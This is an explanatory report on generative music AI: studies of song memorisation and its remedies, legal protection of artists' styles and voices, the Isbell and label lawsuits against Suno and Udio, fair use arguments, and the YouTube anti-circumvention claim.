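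People heard the effect too, but less strongly. Fifteen listeners rated how similar YuE's songs were to the originals on a scale of 1 to 5, ignoring the words. The median was about 3.7 for Mandarin songs and 2.9 for English ones when the lyrics were exact, and 1.6 to 1.8 when they were paraphrased. A score of 2.9 is well short of "almost identical", so the software's 0.95 may exaggerate the likeness. The researchers also chose famous songs and a small number of outputs, so their results show that copying happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

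*YuE* (2025) had reported no extensive copying. Its developers gave the model the original lyrics and a 30-second excerpt of 1,200 training songs, then compared the outputs with the originals using a version-matching network. Both results could be right, since an average training song is much less familiar to the model than "Let It Be". But the developers' method may also have hidden copies. They seem to have compared every output with every original, which makes 1.44 million pairs, and examined the most similar 1%, or 14,400. At most 1,200 of those pairs could be a song and its own remake, so even if the model had copied every song, more than 90% of the pairs they examined would have been something else.

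The largest test so far is *Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026), which gave ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, with no artist names or style descriptions. It then used CLEWS to rank all 2,000 original recordings by similarity to each output. The matching original was among the ten closest for 5.5% of songs (about 110) when ACE-Step's language model also wrote a plan from the lyrics, and for 2.2% without the plan. Chance would give 0.5%.

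This does not measure how often the model copies songs, because a song can be among the ten closest of 2,000 and still have a different tune. But in informal listening, the songs made with a plan resembled the originals more closely in music and structure, and often had the wrong kind of voice or instruments. Vohra and colleagues suggest that the model may be reproducing covers from its training data. They couldn't check, because ACE-Step's developers have not documented the 1.8 million songs they used.

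### Why a small rate matters

Suppose, for illustration, that a service generates seven million songs a day and that one in 1,000 is a near-copy. The service would then produce 7,000 near-copies a day, or about 2.6 million a year.

The nearest measured rates are similar, but they come from quite different systems. Bralios and colleagues' estimate works out at 0.5 to 1 per 1,000, for sound effects that the model generated from its own training captions. Of Neutune's 32 confirmed copies, 31 involved recordings that the company had registered twice. The model had been given an excerpt of the same recording as its prompt, so the likeness may have come from the prompt. That leaves one clear case of memorisation in 994 outputs, from the half of the test that reused the exact inputs from training. The other 497 outputs included none, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, or 42,000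 copies a day in the example. MixAudio generates no vocals and takes no lyrics, and Kim and colleagues expect that adding them would lead to copied compositions.

An average also doesn't show who is affected. If 1% of users pasted in the lyrics of a known song and one in ten of them got its tune back, the overall rate would be one in 1,000 even if nobody else received a copy. The copies would be concentrated in the best-known songs, whose publishers are the most likely to sue.

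### Remedies and what they cost

**Removing duplicates** from the training data is the remedy least likely to reduce quality. *On the de-duplication of the Lakh MIDI dataset* (2025) cites research on language models in which removing duplicates lowered memorisation, shortened training and improved performance. Similar measurements for song generators are lacking. A developer also has to retrain the model, which is affordable by the estimates above, and decide what to do about covers, because keeping only one version of each composition would remove much of jazz, folk and classical music.

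Some developers change the training clips instead of removing them, for example by mixing two together so that the model seldom trains on the exact original. Tango's training included this mixing, but the version trained on 1,000 clips still copied almost everything.

**Filtering prompts.** Suno rejects lyrics that its software recognises as copyrighted. This doesn't affect sound quality, but it can also stop songwriters from using their own published lyrics. Roh and colleagues showed that such filters are unreliable on Suno and other systems.

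**Filtering outputs.** A service can compare each finished song with a catalogue and withhold close matches. Because copies are rare, such a filter can wrongly block many more songs than it correctly stops. In Neutune's audit, musicDNA found 29 of the 32 copies and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 962 stems. At the same rates, a filter on the seven million songs in the example would stop about 6,300 of the 7,000 copies and also block about 218,000 songs that copied nothing. Neutune had set a loose threshold to give its listeners enough to judge. A service would choose a stricter one and miss more copies. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend their own classifier only for selecting cases for experts to review. About three quarters of its AI-remake flags were correct, but a third of the pairs in their benchmark were copies. Copies would be much rarer in ordinary use, so a much larger share of the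 flags would be false.

**Guidance away from training items.** A diffusion model can also change course while it is generating. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance*, tried this on Stable Audio Open. At each step, the software estimates what the finished audio will sound like, finds the closest training clip using CLAP, and steps in only if the similarity σ is above a threshold λ:

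new prediction = usual prediction + [σ > λ] · (g₁ + g₂ + g₃)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if not. The first correction, g₁, weakens the effect of the prompt. The second pushes the output away from the caption of the closest training clip, and the third pushes it away from the clip itself.

The researchers tested the method on 60 training examples that they thought especially likely to trigger copying. Average similarity to the training data fell from 0.69 to 0.40, but the score for how well the audio matched its prompt fell from 0.32 to 0.14. The third correction alone lowered similarity to 0.41, with a prompt score of 0.20, while the first had no effect. Two of the three measures of audio quality improved and the other got slightly worse. According to the paper's abstract, the method doesn't compromise "semantic alignment", but the prompt score fell by more than half.

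The drop in similarity may also be less useful than it looks, because CLAP was used both to steer the audio away from its neighbours and to measure the headline result. Measured with MERT, similarity fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. Since CLAP mostly responds to the general sound, the guidance might change the instruments and leave the tune alone, and nobody in the study checked this by listening. The method also needs access to the training collection for every song it generates, which *Redistribute Ensemble Training for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls impractical.

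### Whether the model contains the song

If a model can reproduce a song, it arguably contains that song. The argument is strongest for melodies. Lyrics don't specify which notes to sing, so if a model given only the lyrics sings the right ones, the information must have come from its parameters. A compressed music file also contains nothing audible until a decoder processes it, but it is still considered a copy. On this view, it doesn't matter that an engineer can't identify which parameters hold "Let It Be".

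AI developers can reply that a model is far too small to be an archive of the songs it was trained on. A model with two billion parameters at two bytes each takes up four gigabytes, while ten million songs as ordinary compressed files take up about 34 terabytes, or 8,400 times as much. The model therefore has an average of 400 bytes per song, which is too little to store every recording but enough to store a melody of 100 notes at two bytes per note. A model also doesn't have to divide its capacity equally among songs, and the experiments on duplicates suggest that it doesn't. The size argument therefore helps a developer more against record labels than against music publishers.

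A second reply is that the user creates the copy by supplying a prompt that could hardly produce anything else. Neutune's one clear case fits both views. The model reproduced the recording in all eight attempts with the original context, which suggests that its parameters held the recording. It never did so without that context, which suggests that ordinary use would never have revealed the recording. The two sides disagree mainly about whether something counts as stored if only a particular prompt can retrieve it, rather than about how the model behaves. The Munich court decided in the GEMA case that it does, but that judgment is not yet final.

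The remedies needed depend on whether a model's parameters count as a copy of the songs. If only the outputs can be copies, a good filter deals with the problem. If the parameters are a copy too, filters and guidance don't remove that copy, and the developer has to retrain the model or get a licence. This matters most for open models such as ACE-Step 1.5, because anyone who downloads the parameters gets whatever songs are in them and can run the model without a filter.

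## Imitating an artist's style or voice

A generated song can sound like a famous singer without reproducing any of that singer's songs. Singers have little protection against this under copyright, which covers particular expression, such as a melody, a lyric or a recorded performance, but leaves styles, such as blues guitar, free for anyone to use.

### What copyright leaves free

American law is especially permissive about imitating sound recordings. Under the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. § 114(b)), a label can stop people from copying the actual sounds on its recording, but not from making a new recording that imitates them, however closely. A tribute band could recreate Adele's recording of "Rolling in the Deep" breath by breath and her label would have no claim, though the band would still need a licence for the composition.

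If a user asks for a new breakup ballad in the style of Adele, whether anyone can object to the song depends on what it has in common with her work.

| What the song shares with Adele's work | Protection in the US |
|---|---|
| Genre, mood, subject | None |
| Production manner, such as a sparse piano and a big final chorus | None |
| The melody or lyrics of one of her songs | Copyright in the composition |
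| Audio copied from one of her recordings | Copyright in the recording |
| New audio that imitates one of her recordings | None from the recording's copyright |
| A voice that listeners take for hers | No copyright, but some states' laws cover it |
| Her name in an advert for the song | State publicity laws |

Courts sometimes disagree about whether a song copies another song's composition or only its style. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The dissenting judge thought the two songs differed in melody, harmony and rhythm, and objected that the decision let Gaye's family "copyright a musical style". But in 2024 another appeals court ruled that Ed Sheeran had been free to use a common chord progression and rhythm that also appear in Gaye's "Let's Get It On".

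Section 114(b) exempts a soundalike recording only if it is an "independent fixation of other sounds". Congress had human imitators in mind, and a copyright owner could argue that audio from a model trained on the original recordings is not independent of them. Suno says its outputs are new sounds. In a suit brought by the country artist Tony Justice, it argued that no track made on its platform contains "anything like a sample", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno argues none of the millions of tracks made on its platform*. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV has since refused to dismiss Justice's claim that Suno's outputs infringe his copyrights, as Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* reports. The ruling lets Justice look for evidence but doesn't decide whether the outputs infringe.

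### "Heart on My Sleeve"

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song whose vocals sounded like Drake and the Weeknd. Ghostwriter sang the parts and converted the voice with AI software, rather than generating the vocals from a text prompt. The song drew millions of plays on TikTok and hundreds of thousands on Spotify before the main streaming services removed it.

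Universal, the label of both artists, objected strongly to the use of AI, but its copyright claim against the imitation was weak because the tune, words and vocal sounds were all new. YouTube said it removed the song because of a valid copyright notice about a sample, so the takedown did not settle whether cloning a voice is legal. The sample was apparently the short spoken tag that the producer Metro Boomin puts at the start of his tracks. If Ghostwriter had left it out, Universal would have needed another ground, such as publicity law or the services' own rules.

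### Laws that protect a voice

The right of publicity, which in the US comes from state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Two California cases extended it to imitated singing. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. When her manager refused, the agency licensed the composition and hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the federal appeals court for the western states held that it is a wrong to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

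Tom Waits, who refuses on principle to make adverts, won a similar case in 1992, after the snack company Frito-Lay used an imitator of his gravelly voice to sell Doritos. The jury awarded about $2.5 million, and the appeals court upheld nearly all of it.

Federal copyright law can block state claims over the use of a singer's voice, because it overrides state rights equivalent to copyright. The court in Midler's case saw no conflict, since nobody can copyright a voice. But in 2006 the same court rejected a publicity claim by the singer Debra Laws over a sample of her voice in a Jennifer Lopez single. The sample came from a recording that her label had licensed, so copyright law governed its use. An AI company can argue that its case is closer to Laws's because it trains on recordings, while a singer can argue that a new voice sounding like hers is what Midler complained of.

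Both successful cases also involved adverts. Someone who generates an Adele-like ballad for a private playlist isn't advertising anything, although the company that charges for the generator is selling a service.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first state law written to address AI voice cloning. It extends the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, both real and simulated. It also allows suits against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. That wording fits a voice-cloning app much better than a general song generator. A record label can sue on behalf of an artist signed exclusively to it.

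The NO FAKES bill would create a national right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. Members of both parties reintroduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025. Online services would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a notice. The bill makes exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and parody, but civil-liberties groups have argued that the takedown system would lead services to remove lawful speech. It would probably do little about style, since a song that merely suggests Adele is not a highly realistic copy of her voice. For this kind of right, the musicians now suing Suno rely only on the laws of individual states and Puerto Rico. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

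In 2025 the Danish government proposed adding a right over one's likeness to the country's copyright law. It would let anyone, famous or not, object to the online sharing of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, and would give performers a separate right against imitations of their performances. Protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. The proposal had broad support in parliament, and the government planned for it to take effect on 31 March 2026.

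American courts have begun to apply the older state laws to AI. Two voice actors sued Lovo for selling AI clones of their voices. People who turned out to be Lovo employees had hired them through the website Fiverr. The judge let their contract and publicity claims proceed but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). A singer suing over a song generator has a harder case, because Lovo had set out to copy two particular people.

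### What a model knows about an artist

Some early models took the artist as an explicit input. Jukebox had a learned set of numbers for each artist. Suno says that it doesn't use artist names as a category of training data. A model trained without artist names could still learn what a given artist tends to sound like, because an artist's recordings share a voice, a writing style and a way of arranging songs. Its parameters would then hold that pattern without a separate file for the artist.

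Vohra and colleagues looked for such patterns inside ACE-Step 1.5 as it processed the 2,000 song lyrics from their copying test. They had replaced any mention of the artist's name in these lyrics with similar-sounding words. They recorded the model's internal numbers for each lyric, trained a simple classifier called a probe to guess the artist from those numbers, and tested it on songs left out of its training. Guessing at random among the 100 artists would be right 1% of the time.

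| What the classifier worked from | Correct artist |
|---|---|
| Which words the lyrics use, and how often | 8.5% |
| The general-purpose text representation that ACE-Step starts from | 15.3% |
| The output of ACE-Step's lyric encoder | 34.4% |
| The same signal where it enters the sound-generating network | 29.2% |
| The generated song | 10.9% |
| The original recording | 44.9% |

The lyric encoder converts words into numbers for the model's sound generator. The jump from 15.3% to 34.4% suggests that training on music led the encoder to group lyrics by artist. Genre explains some of the result, since a probe could identify the genre 76% of the time. But when the choice was limited to the 20 artists within a genre, where chance is 5%, the probe still identified the right artist 34% of the time for country and 59% for hip-hop. Hip-hop artists are easier to tell apart by vocabulary alone, and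 counting words identified 40% of them correctly.

The figure for generated songs comes from a classifier that Vohra and colleagues trained on some generated songs and tested on others. It shows that songs made from one artist's lyrics have something in common, but not that they sound like the artist. To test for a resemblance, the researchers could have trained the classifier on the original recordings and tested it on the generated ones, or asked fans to listen. They define artist identity as the label attached to the lyrics and make no claim about how listeners hear it. They also note that they haven't shown that the model uses the information the probe found. Showing this would require changing those internal numbers and measuring the effect on the song.

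Still, the study shows a gap in the usual safeguard of blocking artists' names. Lyrics can point to an artist without naming them, and Vohra and colleagues cite earlier research in which descriptions alone led models to imitate particular artists.

**How Suno handles names.** Suno's filter used to reject prompts that named a band such as Foo Fighters. It now replaces the name with a description, so "Taylor Swift" becomes "Pop", "Country", "Country Pop" and "Synth-Pop", according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed against Suno. They argue that the substitution proves that Suno's system knows who Swift is, but a filter could do this with only a list of names and genres. The musicians also found that the filter missed many less famous names and slight misspellings of famous ones.

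### Isbell's class action against Suno

Jason Isbell, an Americana singer with six Grammys, sued Suno on 31 August 2026 in federal court in Boston. His co-plaintiffs are David Lowery of the bands Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They hope to represent a class that could include millions of musicians. None of the suit's 17 counts is a copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that Suno copied a song or even that they own their recordings.

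The plaintiffs' main claim is that Suno profits from musicians' identities without consent, in breach of the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. They say that typing in a musician's name produces a song, a description and a picture that evoke that person. They also sue under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting someone's voiceprint. The plaintiffs allege that Suno measured and stored features of individual voices, such as pitch contours and breathing. They want damages, Suno's profits from the alleged conduct, and an order to stop it.

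The plaintiffs disclaim ownership of styles such as country and Americana, but many of their examples are mostly style. The prompt "Jason Isbell" produced an Americana song with fingerpicked acoustic guitar, titled "Paper Bell" and illustrated with a paper bell. The title looks like a play on his surname, which a language model could have come up with from the prompt alone. A language model trained on ordinary web pages would also link Isbell with Americana, and it could write that description for a music model that had never processed his name. The plaintiffs argue that since only the name went in, the resemblance must come from how Suno trained and built its system. That may be true of the system as a whole, but it doesn't show that the music model contains a profile of Isbell.

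The examples that involve voices are stronger. When prompted with Tom Waits's name, Suno produced a song that it described as "half-sung, half-growled", the same quality that Frito-Lay had paid an imitator to reproduce. The plaintiffs also typed in "The Chicks", saved the singing from the resulting song as a reusable voice, and had it perform the jingle "Have you driven a Ford lately". Midler had sued Ford, so the plaintiffs probably chose the jingle deliberately. A blind test would be better evidence of whether these voices would fool listeners than the lawyers' descriptions. Fans could hear songs made from the artist's name mixed with songs made from a plain description of the genre, and try to name the artist each time.

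Suno asked the court on 3 November to dismiss the case. Klein (2026) summarises its main arguments in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Suno says that naming an artist is common shorthand for a sound, as when a producer asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and that the constitutional right to free speech protects this practice. It also argues that Congress chose not to give anyone rights in a style, so letting artists sue under state law would create "a shadow state law IP regime". Suno also says that its system turns names into descriptive tags instead of using them directly.

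The free-speech argument is strongest for the user, who is describing a song they would like to hear. It is weaker for a company that uses a musician to advertise. Klein mentions that Suno had already withdrawn an advert featuring Mary J. Blige after learning that she hadn't authorised it. The Midler and Waits decisions favour the plaintiffs on the conflict with copyright, but they come from a different federal circuit and don't bind a court in Boston.

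Suno also raised narrower objections, according to the Korean news site Wikitree's *수노 상대 Jason Isbell 집단소송, 원고 4명서 20명으로…기각 신청도 불발* (2026). Suno argued that the four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they didn't live, and that none of them was an heir who could claim on behalf of a dead musician. It wanted the court to dismiss the biometric claim or pause it until an earlier Illinois suit, led by the songwriter David Woulard, was over.

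On 24 November the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add 16 people, making 20. All three members of The Chicks joined, as did the techno producer Carl Craig, David Longstreth of Dirty Projectors, Phil Elverum of Mount Eerie, Ezra Furman, Lydia Loveless, Laurel Massé, Franz Nicolay, Kealiʻi Reichel, Ike Reilly, Andrew Choi (St. Lenox) and William Pollak (Billy Price). The other two, the widows of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore, are suing as heirs. The new plaintiffs live in ten states, and with the original four they cover all 14 states whose laws the suit invokes. Reilly says he recorded his vocals in Illinois.

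The amended complaint also covers v6, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music and user data. The plaintiffs report that v6 still accepts every name from their first complaint. They argue that a label's permission to use a recording doesn't cover the performer's identity, which the performer would have to license separately. By that argument, v6 could infringe publicity rights even if Suno's description of its training data is accurate.

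In the plaintiffs' tests of Suno's v6, Martie Maguire's name produced a "Texas country" song, although her band, the Chicks, made its best-known albums for Sony, whose music Suno says it left out of the training data. General knowledge about the band could explain that result, as could traces of Suno's older models. When the plaintiffs typed Willie Colón's name without its accent, some of the resulting songs had his name in the lyrics with the accent restored. If those results are accurate, his name reached the part of the system that writes lyrics, which is hard to reconcile with Suno's statement that it replaces names with general descriptions.

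On 25 November, Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the new filing", according to Houghton (2026) in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*. Every claim survives for now, but no report describes a ruling on any individual claim. Judges often deny a motion this way when the complaint it attacked has been replaced, so the headlines about Suno's defeat probably overstate it. Suno can file a new motion against the amended complaint. The added plaintiffs answer most of its objections about who may sue and where, but they don't affect its arguments about free speech and copyright law.

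## The American lawsuits and the fair use defence

Isbell's class action makes no copyright claims, but the American suits with the most money at stake depend on them. Suno and Udio's main defence in those suits is that copying recordings to train a model is fair use. Both companies admit that they took training audio from YouTube, so the parties argue more about whether this was lawful than about what happened.

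### From two lawsuits to four

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Boston and Udio in New York on 24 June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over 560 recordings. Only Sony is still suing Udio (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*), and Sony's first case against it covers 333 recordings.

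The labels learned in May 2025 that Suno's training audio came from YouTube. That September they asked to add a piracy claim, weeks after Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. On 18 August 2026, Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV allowed the claim but refused to let the labels add 61,026 recordings that they had found in Suno's training data using the fingerprinting service Audible Magic. He wrote that a fair use ruling would probably settle the main issue, that Suno was entitled to a timely ruling, and that the labels could sue separately over the additional recordings. A month later they filed a separate suit covering 60,202 recordings.

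The New York case took a similar course. Judge Alvin Hellerstein let Sony's YouTube claim go ahead on 15 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). He refused to add more than 30,000 works to the original 333 because doing so would "expand this action dramatically", as quoted by Udio's lawyers, Latham & Watkins. Sony filed a separate suit over 30,117 recordings in July.

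On 30 October Saylor reset the timetable for the first Suno case, PayAuthors reports. Fact-finding on the YouTube claim was to end on 20 November, the first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide issues without a trial, are due on 22 June 2027. A fair use ruling is therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027, and the losing side will almost certainly appeal. Suno wants the second suit to wait until then, and Saylor suggested in August that a parallel case could be put on hold.

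Smaller rights holders are suing as well. Tony Justice's proposed class action on behalf of independent artists has mostly survived, and Loeb & Loeb (2026) notes that the court relied on the ruling in the labels' case to let his YouTube claim proceed. The November suits over Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music brought in more established owners, including the music publisher Round Hill. A publisher mainly owns rights to compositions, so it can object to a borrowed melody even when a new voice sings it.

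### Three rulings both sides will cite

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on language models trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had produced almost no evidence that its model hurt their sales. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) counted both decisions as victories for AI companies. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, reads *Kadrey* differently. He describes training as "usually not fair use" under Chhabria's reasoning and attributes Meta's win to "poor lawyering" on the other side.

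The third ruling went against an AI company. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search engine on questions that contractors had written from thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries above each court opinion. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose to become Westlaw's direct competitor.

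The ROSS decision helps the labels because the court found the copying unlawful even though ROSS never showed its users a headnote. Its system returned passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. So a company can lose on fair use even if its outputs reproduce none of the plaintiff's work. Suno will reply that ROSS's system was not generative and created no new expression, whereas the purpose of Suno's is to make new songs. None of the three decisions binds the judges in Boston or New York.

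### Purpose, nature and amount

The Copyright Act lists four factors for a judge to weigh when deciding whether a use is fair. The defendant has the burden of proof, and courts usually give the first and fourth factors the most weight.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. The court asks whether the copying serves a new purpose or largely the same one as the original, and whether the use is commercial. In its answer, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, Suno describes the copying as "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and says it served to create a new product. Older cases give this argument some support. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court excused a games company that had copied Sega's code to work out how to make compatible cartridges.

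The labels answer that Suno copied music to make music for the same listeners. Another complaint against the company, Poseidon (2026), calls Suno's product "imitative machine-generated music". The U.S. Copyright Office took a similar view in its May 2025 report on AI training, which courts may consult but need not follow. It considered a model at best modestly transformative if it was trained on one kind of work to produce more of that kind for the same audience. A song generator is in a weaker position on this point than Claude or Llama, which people use for programming, translation and many other tasks that do not compete with novelists.

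Whether Suno's songs replace commercial releases depends partly on what people do with them. Suno (2026) limits free users to personal, non-commercial use of their songs, and gives paying users whatever rights it has in theirs. A parent's birthday song doesn't replace a Universal release, but a track uploaded to Spotify might. Comparing Suno's download records with the tracks that streaming services have identified as Suno's output would show how common each case is.

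The second factor is the nature of the copied work. Copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, so the labels should win this factor, as the authors did in both book cases. This factor rarely changes the result, however. Suno can argue that it wanted only features that copyright doesn't protect, such as the bossa nova rhythm, and experts could test what its models retain.

The third factor is how much the defendant took. Suno took whole recordings, which seems to weigh against fair use. But in 2015 an appeals court let Google scan entire books for a search engine that showed only snippets, because the search wouldn't work otherwise and the snippets couldn't replace the books. By this reasoning, it matters whether Suno needed complete songs and how much of them reaches the public.

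According to Music Business Worldwide, the labels don't currently allege that the outputs infringe, but they reserve that claim in case discovery shows that the outputs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of their recordings. A fair test for copying would run a large random sample of real Suno songs, along with songs made from famous lyrics, through both a fingerprinting service and a version-matching network. Even if the version-matching network found many borrowed tunes, these would mostly infringe compositions, and the labels are suing over recordings.

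Whether Suno needed the labels' music is an awkward question for both sides. The labels' claim that the service can't work without vast copying makes the copying sound necessary, which could help Suno's defence. But v6 leads a ranking of vocal models, and if Suno built it without Universal's and Sony's music, it is hard to see why its earlier models needed that music. Music publishers are already using this argument against Anthropic. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), they say that Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics defeats its defence. The labels' lawyers could make the same argument about v6, but they would have to accept Suno's account of how it trained the model, which they dispute.

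### The effect on the market

The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the potential market for the work. The labels don't allege the simplest harm, which would be a Suno song that people play instead of the recording it copies. They have to rely on two less direct kinds of harm, and legal opinion is divided on both.

| | Lost fees for training licences | Market dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Alsup, *Bartz* | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
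| Judge Chhabria, *Kadrey* | Doesn't count | Could decide many cases, but the authors lacked evidence |
| U.S. Copyright Office, 2025 | Counts where a licensing market exists or is likely | Counts, though the theory is new |

The argument from lost licensing fees can be circular. If training is fair use, nobody owes a fee for it, so a court has to decide whether it is fair use before it can count lost fees as harm. The labels' best reply is that a licensing market already exists. Suno trains on Warner's recordings under licence, and Universal has a deal with Udio. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), courts won't presume that a market for training data exists, and plaintiffs have to prove both the market and the harm. The music industry can show a market more easily now than the authors could in 2025. Suno can answer that companies signed those deals partly to end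 lawsuits, so the prices include the cost of avoiding a trial.

Under the theory of market dilution, a model harms a market by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copies anything. Alsup rejected this theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce a lot of competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison didn't fit, because one person with a language model can turn out works at a rate no class of pupils could match. He wrote that generated novels probably wouldn't hurt sales of Agatha Christie's books but could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed.

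If that is right, the labels are not ideal plaintiffs for the theory, because many of their most valuable recordings are by famous musicians. The musicians most exposed are probably those who make background music or are still looking for a first audience, and many of them aren't signed to Universal or Sony.

The status of the dilution theory is also disputed. An article in the National Law Review points out that Chhabria's remarks have no precedential authority because he decided the case on other grounds. It also says the Copyright Office found no support for dilution in the statute or case law. That isn't a fair summary of the Office's report, which called the theory uncharted territory but endorsed it because the statute refers to any "effect" on the market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, argues in a brief supporting Anthropic that copyright law does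 not recognise dilution as a harm.

AI songs can reduce a label's streaming income because streaming services typically pay from a shared pool. If a service has a pool of $100 million and a label has 30% of the streams, the label gets $30 million. If AI tracks then take 3% of all streams, Deezer's highest estimate, and everyone else's share shrinks in proportion, the label's share falls to 29.1% and it loses $900,000. If 85% of those AI streams are fraudulent and the service doesn't pay for them, the real AI share is about 0.45% and the loss is about $135,000. These are small amounts for a label of that size, but the fair use factor on market harm also covers potential markets. The losses could grow because songs can be generated so cheaply. Suno's Premier plan costs $24 a month for up to 2,000 songs, or 1.2 cents each.

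Suno's lawyers argue that AI music can't dilute what the labels earn, because the labels' deals with streaming services include guaranteed minimum payments and clauses that keep AI tracks out of the royalty pool. To support this argument, Suno wants Apple to testify about its licensing talks and whether it has considered running Apple Music without one or both catalogues. Apple has resisted, and a magistrate judge in California was due to hear the dispute on 1 December, according to Boles (2026), in *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing*.

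The evidence reported so far is mixed. Apple says that it doesn't currently exclude AI-generated content from its royalty pool, which weakens Suno's position. But Michael Nash of Universal told investors in March that the company's agreements include "anti-AI dilution provisions", and that it saw no sign that AI dilution was a material problem for revenue. Apple has also given the parties a list of the tracks it identified as Suno's, with the number of plays for each. This list may be the most useful document in the case, because an economist could use it to check whether plays of the labels' recordings fell faster in the genres and playlists where Suno's tracks are common.

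Even proof that the labels' plays had fallen would not show what caused the fall. The relevant harm is the harm from copying these particular recordings. If Suno could have flooded the market equally well with a model trained only on licensed music, the labels would have lost the same plays. The controlled training experiment described earlier would help to show whether it could have, but nobody has published one.

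### Copyright misuse

Suno's second defence is that the labels have misused their copyrights. Courts created the misuse doctrine to stop owners from using a copyright to control something it doesn't cover. In the leading case, *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a software company had made its licensees promise not to develop competing programs. The court refused to enforce the company's copyright, even against a defendant who had never signed such a promise. An owner who loses on this ground can't enforce the copyright until the misuse has ended and its effects have worn off.

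Music Business Worldwide reports that Suno accuses the labels of extending "an unlawful monopoly over the production and commercialization of music", and that Udio uses the same words against Sony. The theory is that the majors' catalogues are so important to streaming services that the labels can demand broad restrictions on AI music in return. Suno's examples, according to Boles, include Universal's description of its catalogue as the biggest driver of new subscribers and its decision in 2024 to pull its music from TikTok in a dispute that involved AI.

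The misuse defence looks weaker than fair use. The federal appeals court that covers Boston has never clearly adopted the doctrine, and owners are normally free to refuse a licence. A label that asks a service not to promote AI tracks is bargaining over the terms on which it will supply its own music. Suno's case would be stronger if a contract excluded AI music with no connection to the labels' recordings, as that would resemble the promise in *Lasercomb*, so the wording of the streaming deals matters a great deal. Pleading misuse gives Suno a reason to demand those contracts, which would be useful in arguing about market harm even if the misuse defence fails.

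### YouTube's rolling cipher

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a protected work. For measures that only prevent copying, it bans selling tools to defeat them but not using those tools. Suno and Udio argue that YouTube's system only prevents copying.

*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) describes the labels' account of YouTube's "rolling cipher". According to the labels, every video has two addresses, one for the page that people visit and another, which they don't see, for the media file. YouTube scrambles the second address with an algorithm that it changes periodically. The labels say that YT-DL and YT-DLP get past the cipher and download the file directly.

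Suno replies that anyone can play these recordings on YouTube for nothing, so nothing controls access to them. Saylor tested this against three groups of earlier cases:

- **DVD encryption.** A company that used third-party software to decrypt films broke the law, even though anyone with a licensed player could watch them. An authorised way in doesn't excuse a different way in.
- **Printer software.** Lexmark's cartridge check didn't control access to its printer program, because any owner of a printer could read the program straight from the memory. Locking the back door means little if the front door has no lock.
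- **Borrowed passwords.** Someone who logs in with another person's password has gone through the measure without permission, which the section doesn't forbid.

He thought YouTube was closest to the DVDs, at least on the facts the labels alleged. On Suno's reasoning, he wrote, disc encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a free player with every disc. There was also no sign of an unlocked front door, if YouTube's own player has to deal with the cipher before it can play anything.

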